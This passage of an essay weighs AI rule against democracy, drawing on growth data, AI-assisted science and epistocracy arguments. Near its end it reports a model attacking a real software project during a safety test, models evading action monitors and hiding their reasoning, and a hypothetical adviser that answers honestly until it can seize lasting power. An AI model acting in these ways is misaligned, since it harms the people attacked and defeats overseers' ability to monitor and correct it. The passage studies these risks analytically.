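One possible cause of the wider spread is that an autocracy's results depend more on who rules it. This is hard to test, because a bad economy can bring down a ruler. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of these deaths was unrelated to the economy. For each death, they compared growth in the five years before and after, and tested whether the change was larger than the country's usual ups and downs.

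Growth changed unusually often after the deaths of autocrats. A ruler one standard deviation better than another raised growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest where autocrats faced no political parties or legislature. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after his death. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, then grew by 2.4% a year as his successor moved towards free markets and peace. But growth slowed in other countries, and the average change across all 57 deaths was close to zero.

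The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth, but there were only 22 such deaths, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a method that doesn't depend on deaths. They shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served and checked whether the real order fitted the growth figures better than the shuffled ones. They too found that leaders matter more in autocracies.

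Growth records rarely show which leaders are good, so they give a country little help in choosing an autocrat. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, found a clear effect on growth, good or bad, for only about 45 of 650 leaders. Most leaders serve too briefly, and growth is too erratic, for anyone to separate skill from luck. Judging leaders by average growth during their terms produced larger errors than assuming they were all equally good. The leader with the largest positive effect, Seretse Khama of Botswana, was elected.

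### Why avoiding disasters can matter more than the average

For someone who cares about expected value, a wider spread of results is not bad in itself, since good surprises can make up for bad ones. But an irreversible loss also removes everything that could have come later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one form of government has a 1% risk of permanent ruin each decade and another has a 0.1% risk. After a thousand years, the first has a 37% chance of having avoided ruin and the second a 90% chance. To be worth choosing, the first would have to produce a future about two and a half times as good when it survives. A slightly higher growth rate is unlikely to do that, because the safer society can reach the same wealth later.

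The disasters in the growth data were not permanent. China recovered from Mao's policies and then grew extremely fast. Autocracies' recessions are evidence about permanent ruin only if the two have a common cause, such as a ruler who persists in a mistake because nobody can stop him. Human mortality has also limited how long such mistakes could last. Mao and Machel ruled until they died, but an AI could rule indefinitely.

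### What elections, newspapers and checks contribute

In a democracy, unlike an autocracy, voters pool their judgement, journalists can report failures, politicians have to answer for what they do, and the public can remove a bad government peacefully. Jury theorems and models of diverse problem solvers describe only the pooling of judgement. The other three could give democracies a better record even if voters knew nothing about policy.

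Famine prevention hardly depends on pooled judgement. Governments usually know how to prevent a famine, by distributing food or paying people for public works, so voters only need to be able to punish a government that does nothing. In 2002 Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess compared Indian states, all under elected governments, and found that those with higher newspaper circulation and closer elections gave more help when harvests failed. Accountability may help growth too. Democracy Action Lab reports that between 1980 and 2005, poor democracies with strong institutions of accountability grew by 2.3% a year, compared with 1% for those with weak ones.

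The results for institutionalised autocracies support the same conclusion. These regimes don't let the public choose its rulers, yet on average they grew about as fast as democracies. A ruling party may pool the judgement of its officials, but it can also restrain a reckless leader. Restraint would explain why individual autocrats matter less where there are parties and legislatures. It need not raise average growth, because it blocks good rulers as well as bad ones, and Knutsen finds no sign that stronger legislatures make autocracies grow faster. If growth is as poor a guide to a leader's skill as Easterly and Pennings found, voters can't fine-tune economic policy, but elections are probably better at removing governments whose failures are obvious.

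The comparison of the many with the few is also indirect, because even in democracies a small number of politicians make most of the decisions, under rules that let the public replace them. The data therefore support the right to dismiss rulers more than a public vote on every question, as does Anderson's argument about feedback. They can't fully separate the effects of that right from those of free speech, courts and honest elections, because these tend to arrive together, and countries weren't assigned their governments at random.

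All the autocrats in these data were human, and none had a superintelligent adviser. Many failed for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Blattman and colleagues describe rulers who reward a narrow group of supporters, promote loyal subordinates over competent ones and hear only good news because people fear them. An AI ruler might measure harvests directly instead of relying on frightened officials, and it would have no relatives to enrich. But the people who controlled it might have the same incentives as earlier autocrats. No government in the record had a ruler far more competent than everyone else, so we can't tell from the record whether such competence would make up for losing any way to remove the ruler.

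## The record of research before and after AI systems joined it

No government has had a ruler far more capable than everyone else, but some branches of research now have AI systems that come close to this. For centuries, discoveries came from many people who chose their own problems and worked largely independently. In 2026 a few AI systems began to solve famous problems that those people had not solved.

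### Why scattered effort seemed necessary

Michael Polanyi, the philosopher of tacit knowledge, argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that nobody could usefully direct science from the centre. He compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. A group that waits for a leader's orders is only as good as the leader, but people working in sight of one another can each see when a new piece fits and look for the next step it makes possible. Published results coordinate scientists roughly as prices coordinate Hayek's traders. Polanyi's main premise was that no single scientist understands more than a small part of science. An AI system that has read most of the literature weakens that premise.

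The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave a different reason in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). A community does better if some of its members pursue a less promising approach, even though each of them might prefer the more promising one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten teams are looking for a vaccine. One approach has a 60% chance of being workable, another has an independent 30% chance, and each team on a workable approach has a 50% chance of success. The chance of a vaccine is just under 60% if all ten teams choose the first approach, and 71% if six choose the first and four the second.

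Kitcher argued that ambition can produce nearly the right split of teams between approaches. Suppose each successful approach earns a prize, which the teams that chose it share equally. A team that leaves the crowd for the neglected approach swaps a 60% chance of a tenth of a prize for a 15% chance of a whole one. Teams keep moving until three are on the second approach, which gives a 70% chance of a vaccine. A planner could instead assign six teams to the first approach and four to the second. Kitcher's argument therefore supports a spread of approaches, but supports free choice only where no planner would arrange that spread.

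### What happened when scientists adopted AI

The largest study of AI's effect on this spread is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves. They trained a language model to recognise AI-assisted research from titles and abstracts, and it identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. The model scored 0.875 against human experts' labels, on a scale where 1 means it found every AI-assisted paper and flagged no others.

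Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. They also worked in smaller teams and led projects sooner.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years before a junior scientist leads a project | 7.33 | 8.70 |
| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 | 2.89 |
| Established scientists per team | 3.58 | 4.01 |
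| Inequality of citations between papers (0 = equal, 1 = one paper gets all) | 0.754 | 0.690 |

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a program that turns each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and calculated each batch's "knowledge extent",

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the batch. KE is thus the distance from the centre to the most remote paper. It was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and AI papers covered less ground in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. A second measure, which depends on how evenly papers are spread over topics, gave the same result.

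Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that built on the same conventional one. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around a popular result without engaging with each other, and sometimes duplicate work. The amount of available data seemed to matter a lot to where AI research clusters, while a topic's earlier impact and funding explained almost nothing. Hao and colleagues worry that science could settle on local peaks, much as the densely connected groups did in network simulations.

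The study is observational, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious scientists in rich laboratories may be quicker to adopt AI, and prolific scientists have more chances to publish a paper that uses it. The advantage persisted when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. That comparison rules out some of these explanations, but not a difference in ambition that appears only later.

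The narrowing is hard to interpret because the study compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, rather than science with AI and science without it. Papers that share any one tool, such as an electron microscope, probably cover less ground than papers that don't. Adding a narrow group of papers to a wide one doesn't reduce the range of the whole. Science as a whole narrows only if AI draws people away from subjects they would otherwise have studied. That is plausible given the rewards, but the comparison doesn't measure it. In addition, most of the AI in these papers was conventional machine learning, and the data end in early 2025.

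AI can also widen research by supplying missing data. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, which laboratories could previously determine only through slow experiments. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins whose structure was already known. Early-stage drug development has not yet shown a similar rise. The result fits Hao and colleagues' explanation that researchers go where the data are, which implies that a system producing data on neglected subjects will draw researchers to them.

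Individual papers can become more original while the field becomes more uniform, as happened with the short stories that people wrote using ideas from AI. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI score higher on several measures of novelty and on citations, though this depends on how researchers use it. The papers with the most novel subjects tended to come from researchers who adapted AI to their field instead of importing a finished tool.

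### Problems the community had not solved

Mathematics gives the most direct evidence of what a few systems can discover. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this period the craziest six months in the history of mathematics.

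Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which determine how far the number of primes below a given limit can differ from a simple estimate. Generations of mathematicians had worked on it. Shortly before the proof, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Problems by the end of the year. These are seven famous questions, including Riemann's.

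Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the right statement, and several checkers in different programming languages found the proof valid. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid proof.

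A small team can therefore discover what a large community has not. This is strong evidence that hard discoveries don't always need many independent minds, but three facts limit what we can conclude from it.

A person took part in the search for the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge described steering the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Although few took part in the final step, it drew on the knowledge of many. The proof rests on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that hundreds of people built, and Claude learned from the writings of many more.

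Mathematics also suits this kind of search unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a good contribution is as easy to recognise as it is on Hong and Page's ring. Williams suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming.

Finally, a list of solved problems gives no success rate, because it leaves out the problems the systems failed to solve. It also doesn't show what people would have found with more time. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and other mathematicians made it public within hours of Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo says the 940-page manuscript is far from ready. If it is correct, there will be two independent proofs, and the human one may be easier to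 learn from.

### A human technique and a faster search

The search for unusual elliptic curves shows how AI systems can extend a human idea. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Some curves contain infinitely many points whose coordinates are fractions, and mathematicians can generate these from a few starting points by a fixed rule. The rank is the smallest number of starting points needed, apart from a finite set of exceptions. High ranks are rare, and nobody knows whether there is a maximum.

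In 2006, Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 by searching a family of fairly high-rank curves for members with even higher rank. He and Zev Klagsbrun did not reach 29 until 2024. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reports that AI raised the record to 30 and then 31 in August 2026. Bischoff writes in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude needed only days. According to a November article in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the record has since risen to 32, and the AI searches relied on the technique Elkies pioneered.

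As with proofs, people can check such a record without trusting whoever set it. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's entry for *curve #302* gives an equation whose last coefficient has 99 digits, together with 31 independent points on the curve. Anyone with a computer can confirm that the points satisfy the equation.

Here people supplied the method, and AI used it much faster than they had. If that division of labour were permanent, AI would still need a varied human community to invent methods. The elliptic curves can't show that it is permanent, because a searcher with a good method has little reason to invent another. The Riemann proof would be better evidence, because mathematicians expected any proof to need new ideas, but they haven't yet worked out which ideas it contains.

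### Who chooses the questions

In September 2026, before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be a good target because solving it took new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students. An AI system can produce the answer without new ideas or the discussion and teaching that followed from them. The medallists fear that companies racing to solve problems as a benchmark will damage the community that develops ideas and trains students.

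The Riemann proof has some of the features they feared. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it is about 60,000 pages long and that no paper explains it. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that people must be able to share and understand a real proof. But knowing the answer is valuable even if nobody understands the proof yet. Hundreds of papers and books contain results that assume the Riemann hypothesis is true, and those results no longer depend on an assumption.

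More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two sharp criticisms of it. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal, but says that universities and journals were rewarding the number of papers, a poor proxy for understanding, long before the AI companies arrived. He also questions the assumption that AI will go on improving only at proofs.

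AI may well learn to explain its proofs, but explanations are harder to test, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid but only readers can report whether an explanation has helped them. Failed attempts can also teach people something that a finished answer doesn't. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He failed, but discovered that if you list the nth powers and keep taking differences between neighbours, you end up with a constant sequence.

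Someone who cares only about outcomes can value understanding because it leads to further discoveries, or because it is part of a good life. Either way, it matters who chooses the questions. In Polanyi's republic, researchers choose them, but the companies that own the most capable systems now choose many, and a famous problem brings more publicity than an obscure but useful one. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, warns that such publicity distorts the public's idea of what mathematics is for. The supply of data also seems to influence which questions are chosen in the natural sciences, though neither fame nor plentiful data reliably indicates that a question is important.

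Critics have proposed spreading this power more widely. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) calls for democratic oversight of AI companies, which would give the public some say over the companies' choices. The Leiden Declaration, which Harris co-authored, calls for governments to fund public computing facilities as an alternative to the companies' own, according to The Next Web. These facilities would let more groups pursue questions that no company finds attractive.

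In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher argued that which truths are worth finding depends on people's interests, and that a society should pursue the questions its citizens would choose after learning from experts and from each other. He rejected a simple vote on research projects because uninformed voters would choose badly. His ideal specifies what the agenda should be, so in principle a ruler or an AI system could work it out without giving citizens any power. Either one would have to predict what citizens would want after a discussion that never took place, which is harder than predicting their answers to a survey.

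### Many agents, few owners

Laboratories run many AI agents in parallel, so discovery by AI isn't necessarily the work of a single mind. FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2023, shows how a parallel search can preserve variety. A language model writes short programs, and an automatic test scores them. The system keeps the programs in separate groups, called islands, so that one early success can't take over the whole search. Every few hours it clears the weaker half of the islands and restarts them with good programs from the others. FunSearch improved a record in the cap set problem, the problem of finding the most points that fit on a certain grid with no three in a line.

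The islands are a deliberate use of the limited communication that helps groups in network models. A company could likewise assign AI agents to unpromising approaches in the proportions Kitcher's reasoning recommends. Discovery can therefore stay distributed across different approaches without many people working on them.

Different instructions and separate islands make copies of one model less alike, but an idea the model never produces will be missing from every island. Rivalry between companies adds some variety. For example, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster pursued their own solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and announced a stronger result than OpenAI's. But different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes, as the experiments on shared errors showed.

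The owner of a thousand agents can also stop all of them at once, just as a planner can cut off every research team. Masullo spent more than a decade on the Riemann hypothesis without needing a company's permission to continue.

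## The thought experiment of an adviser better than everyone

Suppose an AI system is more likely to be right about public questions than any one person or all people together. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue 2025) considers what would follow if such a system ruled. If only outcomes matter, it seems that the system should rule, because it makes fewer errors than any crowd, and people with local knowledge can report what they know without holding power.

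However, a judge who is better than everyone may still do better with help, as the adviser in the earlier example did when it voted with two less accurate but independent societies. Human judgement is useless only if the system has also already taken account of everything it could learn from human judgement. This assumption is worth granting because it creates the hardest case for democracy.

### Objections written for human experts

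Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy fail when the ruler is an AI, and several well-known objections do seem to depend on the experts being human. Gibbons, in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy*, describes the objection that people who know a lot about politics may share other traits that distort their judgement, so a test of political knowledge could also select for those traits. An AI may also have picked up biases in training, but we are supposing that it is right more often than people despite them. Critics also object that epistocracy would give more votes to groups that are already privileged. Under AI rule nobody has a vote, so no group has more votes than another, though the people who control the system might have a great deal of power.

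In *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, Vandamme (2019) objects to a hypothetical council of people who have passed an exam in political competence, because of the outcomes he expects from it. He allows that the members might be better than voters at choosing means to given ends, but he expects them to favour people like themselves, because no ruler is reliably impartial. Giving everyone an equal vote and making rulers answer to everyone reduces that risk. If being right about public questions includes weighing everyone's interests fairly, the assumption that the adviser is better than everyone rules out this bias too. Vandamme concedes that his argument may not defeat every hypothetical case, though he thinks such cases are implausible in practice.

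*Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that epistocracy can't be put into practice because nobody has a way to identify the politically competent. This objection still applies when the ruler is an AI system, because we have supposed that the system is better than everyone, but not that anyone can tell that it is.

### What a people can achieve

Donahue's own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as a body, adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. If an AI ruler ordered a country to take in a million refugees, individual families could still be generous, but the country would not have made a decision it could be proud of, as it would if it had voted to accept the considerable sacrifice. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* similarly argues that even a system that perfectly predicted what citizens would judge best would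 leave out the act of deciding together and the responsibility that comes with it.

Moral achievement could count as part of a good outcome, because the V in Greaves's formula stands for the value of the future, which can include anything valuable. Someone who thinks that what peoples achieve together makes a future better therefore has a reason to favour broad choice, even if they judge only by outcomes.

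But they would have to weigh that achievement against everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI rule has a 1% risk of permanent ruin each century and that democracy, which makes more mistakes, has a 5% risk. Moral achievement would have to make the future about 4% more valuable to compensate for one century of the extra risk, and about 51% more valuable to compensate for ten. It could therefore justify somewhat worse hospitals but hardly a much higher risk of extinction.

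A decision may also count as a people's achievement even if they did not work out the right answer alone. A smoker who quits on a doctor's advice has still achieved something, because the hard part was quitting. Similarly, in many admired moral decisions, people already knew what was right but had to make sacrifices to do it. A well-advised democracy could therefore have a record of moral achievement. An AI ruler that valued such achievement could also leave some important choices to the public, though the public's decisions may seem less of an achievement if the ruler could take back that power at any time.

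### Knowing better and being in charge

Estlund, who defends democracy on partly epistemic grounds, denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. He put the point in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Some principle has to connect knowledge with authority, and it can't be that whoever knows best may rule, because we would then have to decide whether Catholicism is true to find out whether Catholics may rule everyone else. Estlund thinks expertise justifies power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. He doubts that any division of citizens into those who know and those who don't would be that widely acceptable.

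Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer has a duty to hold a prisoner whom a jury has properly convicted, even if the jury was wrong. The verdict creates this duty partly because trials tend to reach the truth. Estlund argues that democratic laws can likewise bind people if democracy does better than chance and is the most accurate procedure that reasonable people could accept. He doesn't deny that some experts might be more accurate than any democracy.

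Caplan answered that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), he added that majorities also order people about. If a panel of economists stops a majority from imposing a tariff, it protects consumers from the majority. Estlund agreed that majorities are bosses too, but held that some bosses are legitimate for reasons other than knowing best. Mulligan (2015), in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, objects that Estlund's standard would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. In a reply that Caplan describes in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that incompetent people should not have power over others, without claiming that experts have a right to rule.

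Someone who cares only about outcomes can accept Estlund's argument and still think power should go wherever it produces the best results. The argument is about what entitles one person to coerce another, not about what happens under each arrangement.

Even so, whether people accept a ruler can affect the results. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, points out that different procedures may make different options available, so a mediocre choice from a good set of options can be better than the best choice from a poor set. Suppose an AI ruler designs a vaccination plan that would prevent 80% of deaths among those who follow it, but only 60% of people do, because the rest resent having no say. An elected government's plan would prevent 70% of deaths among those who follow it, and 90% of people do. The first plan prevents 48% of deaths overall and the second 63%. The AI ruler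 could foresee the resentment but not avoid it, since people would resent any plan it imposed, though it could still recommend a plan to the elected government.

### Advice for everyone

Arandjelović, in *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, argues that AI should help replace democracy with something better. But if everyone can consult a superior AI system, it also removes the traditional case for rule by a few people, which is that they know more than the rest.

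Let q be the adviser's accuracy, p the accuracy of the deciders when they rely on themselves, and f the share of questions on which they follow the advice. If they ignore it on a random selection of questions, they are right with probability

f × q + (1 − f) × p

If two groups each follow the advice a fraction f of the time, the gap in accuracy between them is (1 − f) times what it was without advice. The table shows the case where the adviser is right 99% of the time and, without advice, a small ruling group is right 80% of the time and an electorate 60%.

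| Share of questions on which deciders follow the advice | Accuracy of the few | Accuracy of the electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 60% |
| 50% | 89.5% | 79.5% |
| 90% | 97.1% | 95.1% |
| 100% | 99% | 99% |

An electorate that always followed the advice would be exactly as accurate as an AI ruler. Its members' errors would no longer be independent, but that wouldn't reduce accuracy here, because we have supposed that independent crowds do worse than the adviser. Superior advice is therefore a reason to consult the adviser and listen to it, but not in itself a reason to prefer AI rule, or rule by a few advised people, to an advised democracy.

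This shows only that an obedient electorate would do as well as an AI ruler. Someone who judges by outcomes has reason to prefer the electorate only if the power to disobey is sometimes useful. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI's aims are bad and that obeying it forever would ruin the future. Suppose also that an electorate that can still overrule it would notice the problem in half of those cases and stop in time, which cuts the risk to 2.5%. Advised democracy is then better as long as it loses less than about 2.6% of the value of a good future by ignoring good advice. If the electorate would never notice the problem, its power to disobey can only make outcomes worse.

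A small group of advised rulers could also stop following bad advice. But they might reject good advice that threatened their position, and nobody could remove them for it.

### Advised assemblies and assisted citizens

*Machine Advisors* (Špecián 2024) proposes that language models replace the human experts who advise parliaments and similar assemblies. Human experts are scarce and busy, and they often explain themselves badly. They also rarely go outside their own subject, while most public problems involve several. A model is available at any hour and can explain a technical paper in everyday language, and members can steer the conversation. It also has no career to protect, although its training gives it values of its own.

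Špecián worries less about factual errors than about an AI model imposing those values, because an adviser has to choose what to emphasise and how to frame it. He relies on debate and majority voting to catch bad advice. He also suggests training a model for the role, teaching members to ask better questions and having several models argue against each other. These safeguards work best when members can compare the advice with other sources. If they all consult the same AI model, and copying passes the threshold in the opinion-leader model, a majority vote will repeat the AI's mistakes. Rival AI models may also share the same errors.

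The political economist Andrew Hall would have AI advise citizens too. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, he argues that people have too little time to watch their representatives, who can therefore serve their own ends or get lazy. A personal AI agent could follow council meetings, track what representatives do between elections, respond to official consultations and suggest how to vote. Hall thinks intelligence could make governments better informed and representatives more faithful, though he doesn't expect it to resolve conflicts of values.

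Hall's own experiments show how far current agents are from this. Agents that advised on shareholder votes matched professional advisers quite well, but small changes in the wording of a proposal easily reversed their recommendations. When he asked a group of agents to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and got almost nothing of substance done. In Japan, models told left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because they could read the party's website but little established journalism.

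Shared advice could also help people act together. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, imagines that everyone has a trustworthy adviser and knows that others do too. If AI systems that design better AI systems were about to cause a dangerous acceleration, people everywhere would learn this, expect others to have learned it and agree to stop. Independent judges, by contrast, might each reach the right answer without knowing that the others had. But Goldhaber also lists reasons for doubt, including that advisers may flatter their users and that companies' advisers may play down the dangers of AI. If everyone trusted the same bad advice, they could just as easily act together on a mistake.

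### Delay, ignored advice and unequal access

Democratic decisions take time. If an epidemic doubles every three days and a parliament takes three weeks to agree on a response, the number of cases will grow 128-fold before it acts. A parliament can avoid much of this delay by authorising the AI system in advance to act within set limits, while keeping the right to withdraw that permission. Hall likewise wants people to approve the most important steps, such as deploying a powerful new model, but not every decision. But emergency powers tend to last and expand, and a state would also be under pressure to delegate everything if its rivals did.

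Ignoring advice could reduce accuracy more than the earlier formula suggests, because people are most likely to reject advice when their own intuitions are strong, and those intuitions are sometimes badly wrong. Suppose the electorate follows the advice on 90% of questions but is right on only 30% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 92.1%, compared with the AI ruler's 99%. Leaving people in charge is worth this loss of accuracy only if their power to refuse sometimes prevents something worse.

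Unequal access is a more serious threat to the argument, because it restores the competence gap. If a company keeps a model that is right 99% of the time and sells the public one that is right 90% of the time, its owners can again claim to know better than the electorate. In contests such as elections and lawsuits, even a small advantage can decide the result. Giving everyone the same model doesn't guarantee equal use. Hall reports that people take up AI unevenly, many distrust it, and experienced users get more from it.

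Hall also points out that the companies own the agents and can change them at any time. A citizen might ask her agent to file a complaint against the company that runs it, and the agent might side with the company. Hall wants agents to owe their users something like a lawyer's duty to a client, with technical safeguards that make violations detectable. Without these protections, the company can influence millions of voters through the voters' agents, and a few people may end up with the power that the vote was meant to spread.

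### Is political judgement different?

Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, rejects the supposition that an AI adviser could be better than everyone. He argues that political questions are ambiguous and depend on context, while AI applies fixed rules to a world reduced to binary categories. This describes older software better than current models. Language models routinely interpret ambiguous text, and AI systems now match the best human forecasters on questions with uncertain answers.

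Innerarity's other argument, which doesn't depend on the technology, is that politics begins when people have learned all that can be known and consulted the experts, but still don't know what to do. If no option is better than the others at that point, neither the AI system nor the electorate can be better at finding one, so the argument removes the AI system's advantage without giving the public one. If some options are better but nobody knows by what standard, people disagree about aims, and skill at forecasting doesn't settle that disagreement.

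### How a novice recognises an expert

Nobody can act on the supposition that an adviser is better than everyone without some reason to believe it. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can tell which of two rival experts to trust. The novice can compare the experts' arguments, credentials and past records, look for bias or self-interest, and see which of the two other experts agree with.

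Most of this evidence is weak when the expert is a superhuman AI system. A very capable system may argue persuasively for a false conclusion. Other AI systems may agree with it because they share its errors, and the humans who issue its credentials may understand it little better than the novice does. Its owners' interests may also affect its advice.

A record of past answers is better evidence, because people can often check an answer they could never have worked out. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse occurs. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that people can apply this test without understanding the authority's reasoning, as long as they can still judge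 its results.

The record has to be long to justify great confidence. If an adviser makes no errors on n questions, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. It would therefore need about 3,000 correct answers in a row to show that it errs less than once in a thousand questions. Even then, the conclusion covers only questions like those in the record. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses a definition of epistemic authority as relative to a person, a domain and a time. By that definition, a system could be an authority on next year's unemployment rate without being one on how much unemployment a society should accept.

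Identifying the expert can also take so much effort that deferring gains nothing. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016) argues that obeying an expert doesn't help people when learning what the expert requires is at least as hard as working out the answer themselves. He thinks that where people do have reason to follow an expert, different citizens usually have reason to follow different ones, so no expert gains authority over everyone. An AI system with an outstanding public record might overcome this problem, but rival systems that each appealed to a different political camp would not.

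### An adviser's aims

An adviser can know the right answer and recommend another one. A long record of correct answers is evidence of ability, but it may be only weak evidence of aims. Suppose we start by thinking there is a 5% chance that an adviser has bad aims, and suppose an adviser with bad aims would answer every ordinary question correctly until it could gain lasting power. After 10,000 correct answers, our estimate should still be 5%, because a good adviser and a bad one would have produced the same record.

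Current AI systems can already act against their own judgement. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When researchers there repeated the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

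Somebody also has to choose the system's aims before it can advise anyone. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether the public or experts in ethics should choose them. One argument for the public is that people may know best what is good for them, and experts may be biased against certain groups. The jury theorem is another, but it could also support asking experts, and it assumes a correct answer, which fits poorly with the moral uncertainty that was a reason to ask the public.

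Steingrüber and Baum also consider a reason that doesn't depend on outcomes, which is that AI systems can force people to live by values they don't share. If your assistant refuses to buy meat, someone else's values are limiting what you do. They argue that this isn't coercion if you can easily buy the meat yourself or switch to another assistant, but it might be if everyone had to shop through one system. They favour combining expert judgement with public participation, and guarding against monopolies and systems that all have the same values. Readers who care mainly about outcomes have a further reason to want several systems, because differences between their recommendations may reveal that one has bad aims.

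### Models that are harder to monitor

If overseers can't tell a system's aims from its record, they need to see how it reaches its answers and what it does when there is no sign that anyone is watching. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. One important kind of evidence is the reasoning many models write before they act.

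*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make leading models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

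In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend at OpenAI. Models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing it down. Some later stages of training can also increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

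Neither study tested political advisers, and a system that is hard to monitor may still have good aims. Better ways of examining a model's internal workings might also make up for the loss of written reasoning. But if the trend continues, evidence that the adviser deserves trust will become harder to find as its advice becomes more valuable.

### Many checkers with the same evidence

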